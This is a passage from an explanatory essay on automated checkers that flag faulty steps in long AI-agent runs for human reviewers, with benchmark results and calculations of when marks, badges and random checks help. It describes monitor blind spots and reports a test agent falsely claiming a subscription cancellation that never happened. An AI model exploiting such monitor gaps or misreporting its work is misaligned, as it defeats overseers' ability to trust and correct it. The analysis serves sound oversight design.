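Until someone runs that experiment, a calculation can give a rough idea of when marks help. It needs the checker's hit rate, which researchers have been estimating since 2025, and the chances that a reviewer opens marked and unmarked steps. Nobody has measured those chances for agent runs, so they have to be assumed.

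### Finding the faulty step

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents and introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A model has to name the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these steps by hand and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

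Zhang and colleagues tested three automatic methods, and the best of them named the right step 14.2% of the time. In the short runs, some methods did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 19% of the time. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero. The invented run, at 120 steps, falls within that range.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several leading commercial models on Who&When. The best scores were 52% on the short runs (nine steps on average) and 39% on the long ones (29 steps on average). The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

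Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. With one model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own written answers were right at most 14% of the time. If the same is true of larger models, checkers might improve a good deal without better underlying models.

Other researchers have built more elaborate checkers around existing models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,243 failed web-research runs averaging 73 messages each. Its checker examines each run in three ways, then weighs the resulting diagnoses against the evidence.

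| Checker | Test | Exact step | With near misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 52.7% | 71.7% (within three steps) |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, a successor with planted errors | 80.3% | 95.3% (within three steps) |
| Liang and colleagues | Web research | 44.9% | 58.7% (within a range the annotators accepted) |

Near misses matter for group badges, which only have to lead the reviewer to the right group. On Who&When, simply giving a model the whole run and asking for the faulty step found it exactly only 17.9% of the time, but came within three steps 68.5% of the time. That is almost as good as the elaborate checker. (Many of these runs have only about nine steps, though, so coming within three isn't very hard.)

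All of these checkers were told that the run had failed and had to name a step. Used the same way on a sound run, they would always raise a false alarm. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) set a task closer to ordinary reviewing. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 successful and unsuccessful runs as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the benchmark measured how well models reproduced those labels.

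The best model agreed with the human label on 81.6% of steps. Based on the mix of labels, a checker that called every step correct would have scored about 63%. The best model also found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. Models tended to call steps correct too often, which would cause a review tool to miss faults.

### Planted errors and annotators who saw suggestions

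The 80.3% score on Who&When Pro probably overstates accuracy on real runs. With the same model, the simple method scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro, so the Pro runs must be much easier. Who&When Pro planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that could locate many of these errors from wording alone. It scored the words of each step's reasoning without seeing the task or the rest of the run. It picked the faulty step in 95% of runs from one agent system and in all 311 runs from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked the faulty step in 58.8% of those 311.

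A checker that works this way would be little use for step 87, because "supplier has sent new bank details" is a normal thing to write. The fault is visible only when the step is compared with the earlier ones, none of which confirmed the change. Xu and Gao couldn't tell whether the planted mistakes were obvious from their wording or whether the planting process had left traces.

The 311 runs also gave away the planted error because the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after it. Small models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most nine. So the inflated scores are mainly a problem for checkers trained on planted errors. The checker from Deng and colleagues uses existing models without that training, but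 its score may still be high because the errors are easy to find.

Xu and Gao examined another benchmark in which some failures were planted and others arose naturally. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A company choosing a checker should therefore ask for its results on natural failures.

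The human labels may also make checkers look more accurate than they are. In the web-research study, a model first marked likely error regions in each run and gave its reasons, and one person then accepted, corrected or rejected the suggestions. The marks may have made these annotators overlook faults elsewhere in the run. If another model makes the same mistakes as the one that marked the regions, it will be scored as correct on them.

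Fan and colleagues also showed annotators labels suggested by models, but they tested how the suggestions affected the annotators' labels. A separate group labeled 100 runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. Two annotators who saw suggestions had agreed with each other on 89%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions probably made the work easier without adding much bias, though some bias could also explain the five-point difference.

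Scores can also be too low. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model searched 88 of the Who&When runs for the step where each error began. In 37 of them, it chose an earlier step than the one people had labeled. A checker that marked this earlier step would get no credit on the benchmark, but its mark might be just as useful to a reviewer.

### Faults that a good checker misses

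An average score also doesn't show which faults a checker misses. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this with a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. The test set had 100 sound runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, with 50 runs for each of six kinds of fault.

One small model caught 99% of the faults, but its flags were worthless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 sound ones. A somewhat larger model, told to check each step, caught 85.7% of the faults and flagged none of the sound runs. With only 100 sound runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be right.

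The larger model caught every fault of four kinds, including refunds issued without an eligibility check. This resembles the fault at step 87, where the agent also skipped a check. But the model had a written procedure that required the eligibility check. A checker for the invented run would probably need a similar rule, such as "confirm new bank details with the supplier by phone".

The model did much worse on invented claims in the final reply to the customer, catching only nine of 50. Of the four invented sentences used, it caught one, an apology that offered a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It caught the other three only once in a combined 42 runs. In one run, the agent claimed to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The model checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

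The checker caught natural faults less often than planted ones here too. In 60 runs where a language model controlled the agent, simple rules identified 13 failures, all of them early stops. The checker flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of testing. In seven of the natural cases, the agent's reply sounded as if it had resolved the problem.

### The hit rate at which marks start to help

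Suppose a run has one serious fault. Let r be the checker's hit rate for that fault, a the chance that the reviewer inspects a marked step, and q the chance that the reviewer inspects an unmarked step when other steps have marks. Let u be the chance of inspecting any given step when the tool shows no marks at all. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Then

chance of inspecting the faulty step with marks = ra + (1 − r)q

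Marks help if this is greater than u, which means

r > (u − q)/(a − q)

Suppose a reviewer inspects 95% of marked steps, 20% of unmarked steps when other steps are marked, and 50% of steps when none are marked. Marks then make the reviewer more likely to inspect the faulty step only if the checker's hit rate, the share of faulty steps it marks, is above 40% (0.3/0.75). With a hit rate of 70%, the reviewer inspects the faulty step 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% without marks. With a hit rate of 20%, the figure drops to 35%, so the reviewer would be better off without the marks.

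The best scores on natural failures are close to this threshold. If we treat them as hit rates, a score of 39% on the long Who&When runs gives a 49% chance of inspecting the fault, 44.9% on web research gives 54%, and 52.7% on Who&When as a whole gives 60%. Under these assumptions, today's marks would make little difference in some cases and help modestly in others.

The threshold falls to 18% if the reviewer still inspects 40% of unmarked steps, and rises to 53% if the reviewer inspects none of them.

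Much of the harm in this example comes from the reviewer reading fewer steps. Without marks, the reviewer reads 60 of the 120 steps in half an hour. With ten marks, the reviewer reads an average of 9.5 marked and 22 unmarked steps and finishes in about 16 minutes. If the reviewer spent the other 14 minutes on more unmarked steps, q would rise to 46% and the threshold would fall from 40% to 8%.

This 8% is the share of steps that are marked (10 of 120) and also the break-even validity in the search-time model for highlighted lists. When total reading time stays the same, marks help if they pick out the faulty step more often than random marks would. A checker with a 20% hit rate would then raise the chance that the reviewer inspects the faulty step from 50% to 56%. A weak checker can therefore help reviewers who spend the time it saves on the rest of the run, but harm those who stop early.

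The formula covers only inspection, but the reviewer also has to recognize the fault. If the chance of recognizing it is the same with and without marks, the threshold doesn't change. But a reviewer may take the lack of a mark as evidence that a step is fine. Suppose reviewers normally recognize the fault in 60% of inspections, but in only 40% when the faulty step is unmarked and other steps are marked. The threshold then rises from 40% to 45%.

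### Why the average hit rate can mislead

In the invented run, the checker marked seven of the ten faulty steps but not step 87. Suppose that it never marks changes to bank details and that the reviewer behaves as assumed above.

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless faults inspected, out of 9 | 4.5 | 7.05 |
| Chance of inspecting step 87 | 50% | 20% |
| All faults inspected, out of 10 | 5 | 7.25 |

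The marks clearly increase the total number of faults the reviewer inspects. But if the changed bank account does 100 times as much harm as each of the other faults, the marks raise the expected harm from uninspected faults from 54.5 to about 82, counting each of the other faults as 1. The marks increase expected harm whenever the changed account is more than 8.5 times as harmful as each of the others.

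The support-desk results would show a similar split if the checker's rates per run also held for marks on steps. At its average hit rate of 85.7%, the chance of inspecting a fault would rise from 50% to 84%. For invented claims, which it caught 18% of the time, the chance would fall to 34%. For the three sentences that the checker caught once in 42 runs, the chance would fall to 22%.

A buyer should therefore ask for separate hit rates for the faults that would do the most damage, such as unauthorized payments, deleted files and false statements to customers. These faults are rare, so natural failures may include too few of them to measure a hit rate. Testers can plant more, provided the planted faults don't have the kind of giveaway that Xu and Gao found.

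### How false alarms put badges on groups

Group badges change the calculation because a mark on any step can lead a reviewer to open the whole group. Suppose each group has 20 steps and the checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, with independent errors. A group with no faults then gets a badge 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), about as often as with the loud checker.

If the checker misses a fault, there is still a 62% chance that a false alarm on one of the other 19 steps in the group will give that group a badge. If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, that chance drops to 17%. A checker with fewer false alarms therefore leaves more of its missed faults in groups without badges, which reviewers may never open.

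Suppose the run has six groups and one fault, and the checker's hit rate is 70%. The reviewer opens 95% of groups with badges and 20% of groups without them, and reads every step in an open group.

| Checker and reviewer | Chance of opening the group with the fault | Average number of groups opened | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 87% | 4.3 | 43 minutes |
| 1% false alarms | 76% | 2.4 | 24 minutes |
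| 1% false alarms, with extra groups opened at random | 89% | 4.3 | 43 minutes |

The more accurate checker makes the reviewer less likely to open the right group but saves the reviewer 18 minutes. If the reviewer spends that time opening other groups at random, the chance of opening the right one is slightly higher than with the less accurate checker. The false alarms helped only by making the reviewer read more, and a designer can get the same benefit by adding random checks.

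The first row also understates the harm of false alarms. Reviewers who found that most badges were false alarms would probably open fewer of them. The baggage experiments also showed that a mark on the wrong item can draw attention away from the right one, even when both are in the same bag.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the assumption that false alarms are independent. A checker that wrongly flags one step may also flag the next few steps that build on it. If false alarms came in streaks of five consecutive steps, at the same overall rate of about 5%, they would be concentrated in fewer groups, and only about 21% of sound groups would have a badge. A designer can't work out how many badges reviewers will see from the false-alarm rate alone, and should count them on real runs.

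A checker tends to miss the same faults each time it runs, so repeated passes catch fewer of them than they would if misses were independent. Mohammadi had the larger model check each run three times, with some randomness in its answers. It failed to flag 32 of the 50 invented claims in any of the three passes. More passes, or a second checker built on a similar model, may therefore do little to catch the kinds of fault that the first pass misses.

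### Opening unmarked steps at random

Random checks of unmarked steps don't depend on the checker. Suppose the tool randomly picks a share s of the unmarked steps the reviewer would otherwise skip and requires the reviewer to read them. The chance of inspecting an unmarked fault then rises from q to q + (1 − q)s. The table applies this formula to the 120-step run with ten marks, using the same assumptions about the reviewer as before.

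| Share of skipped steps opened | Extra reading | Fault inspected, 70% hit rate | Fault inspected, 20% hit rate | Hit rate needed for marks to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 72.5% | 35% | 40% |
| 10% | 4 minutes | 75% | 41% | 33% |
| 25% | 11 minutes | 78.5% | 51% | 18% |
| 37.5% | 17 minutes | 81.5% | 59% | 0% |

Random checks help most when the checker is poor. At a 20% hit rate, 11 extra minutes of random checking bring the chance of inspecting the fault back to about what it was without marks. In the last row, the reviewer inspects half of the unmarked steps, the same share as without marks, so the marks can't lower the chance of inspecting any fault.

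These chances hold even if the checker's misses cluster, because the tool chooses the steps at random. But the reviewer still has to recognize the fault, which may be harder for faults the checker misses, as the code-review benchmark suggested.

A tool could also pick whole groups. In the invented run, step 87 is in one of three groups without badges, so reading one at random takes ten minutes and gives a one in three chance of reaching it. Reading 20 steps scattered across the three groups gives the same chance. Reading a whole group is probably better for a fault like this one, because the reviewer may need to see the email and the payment to realize that nobody confirmed the change. When several faults occur close together, reading scattered steps is more likely to turn up at least one of them.

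It isn't clear that either the beginning or the end of a run deserves more of these checks. Liang and colleagues found 45.9% of critical errors in the final third of their web-research runs, but Wang and colleagues found that errors typically began about 18% of the way through a run. The studies used different kinds of runs and defined the start of an error differently, so a tool should sample from the whole run unless the company has data on its own agents.

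Random checks also let a company measure what its checker misses. If reviewers read ten random unmarked steps in each of 100 runs, they will read 1,000 steps in a little over eight hours. If three in every 110 unmarked steps are faulty, as in the invented run, they should come across about 27 faults, enough for a rough estimate of the checker's overall hit rate.

A sample of 1,000 unmarked steps is too small to rule out rare, serious faults. Even if none of them contained a changed bank account, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% of unmarked steps (at 95% confidence), or about one in every three runs of this length. For these faults, it makes more sense to choose steps by what they could damage. Step 87 looks like forty other steps in which the agent updated a record. Reading all 41 would take about 20 minutes and would certainly include step 87, while 41 unmarked steps picked at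 random would include it only 37% of the time.
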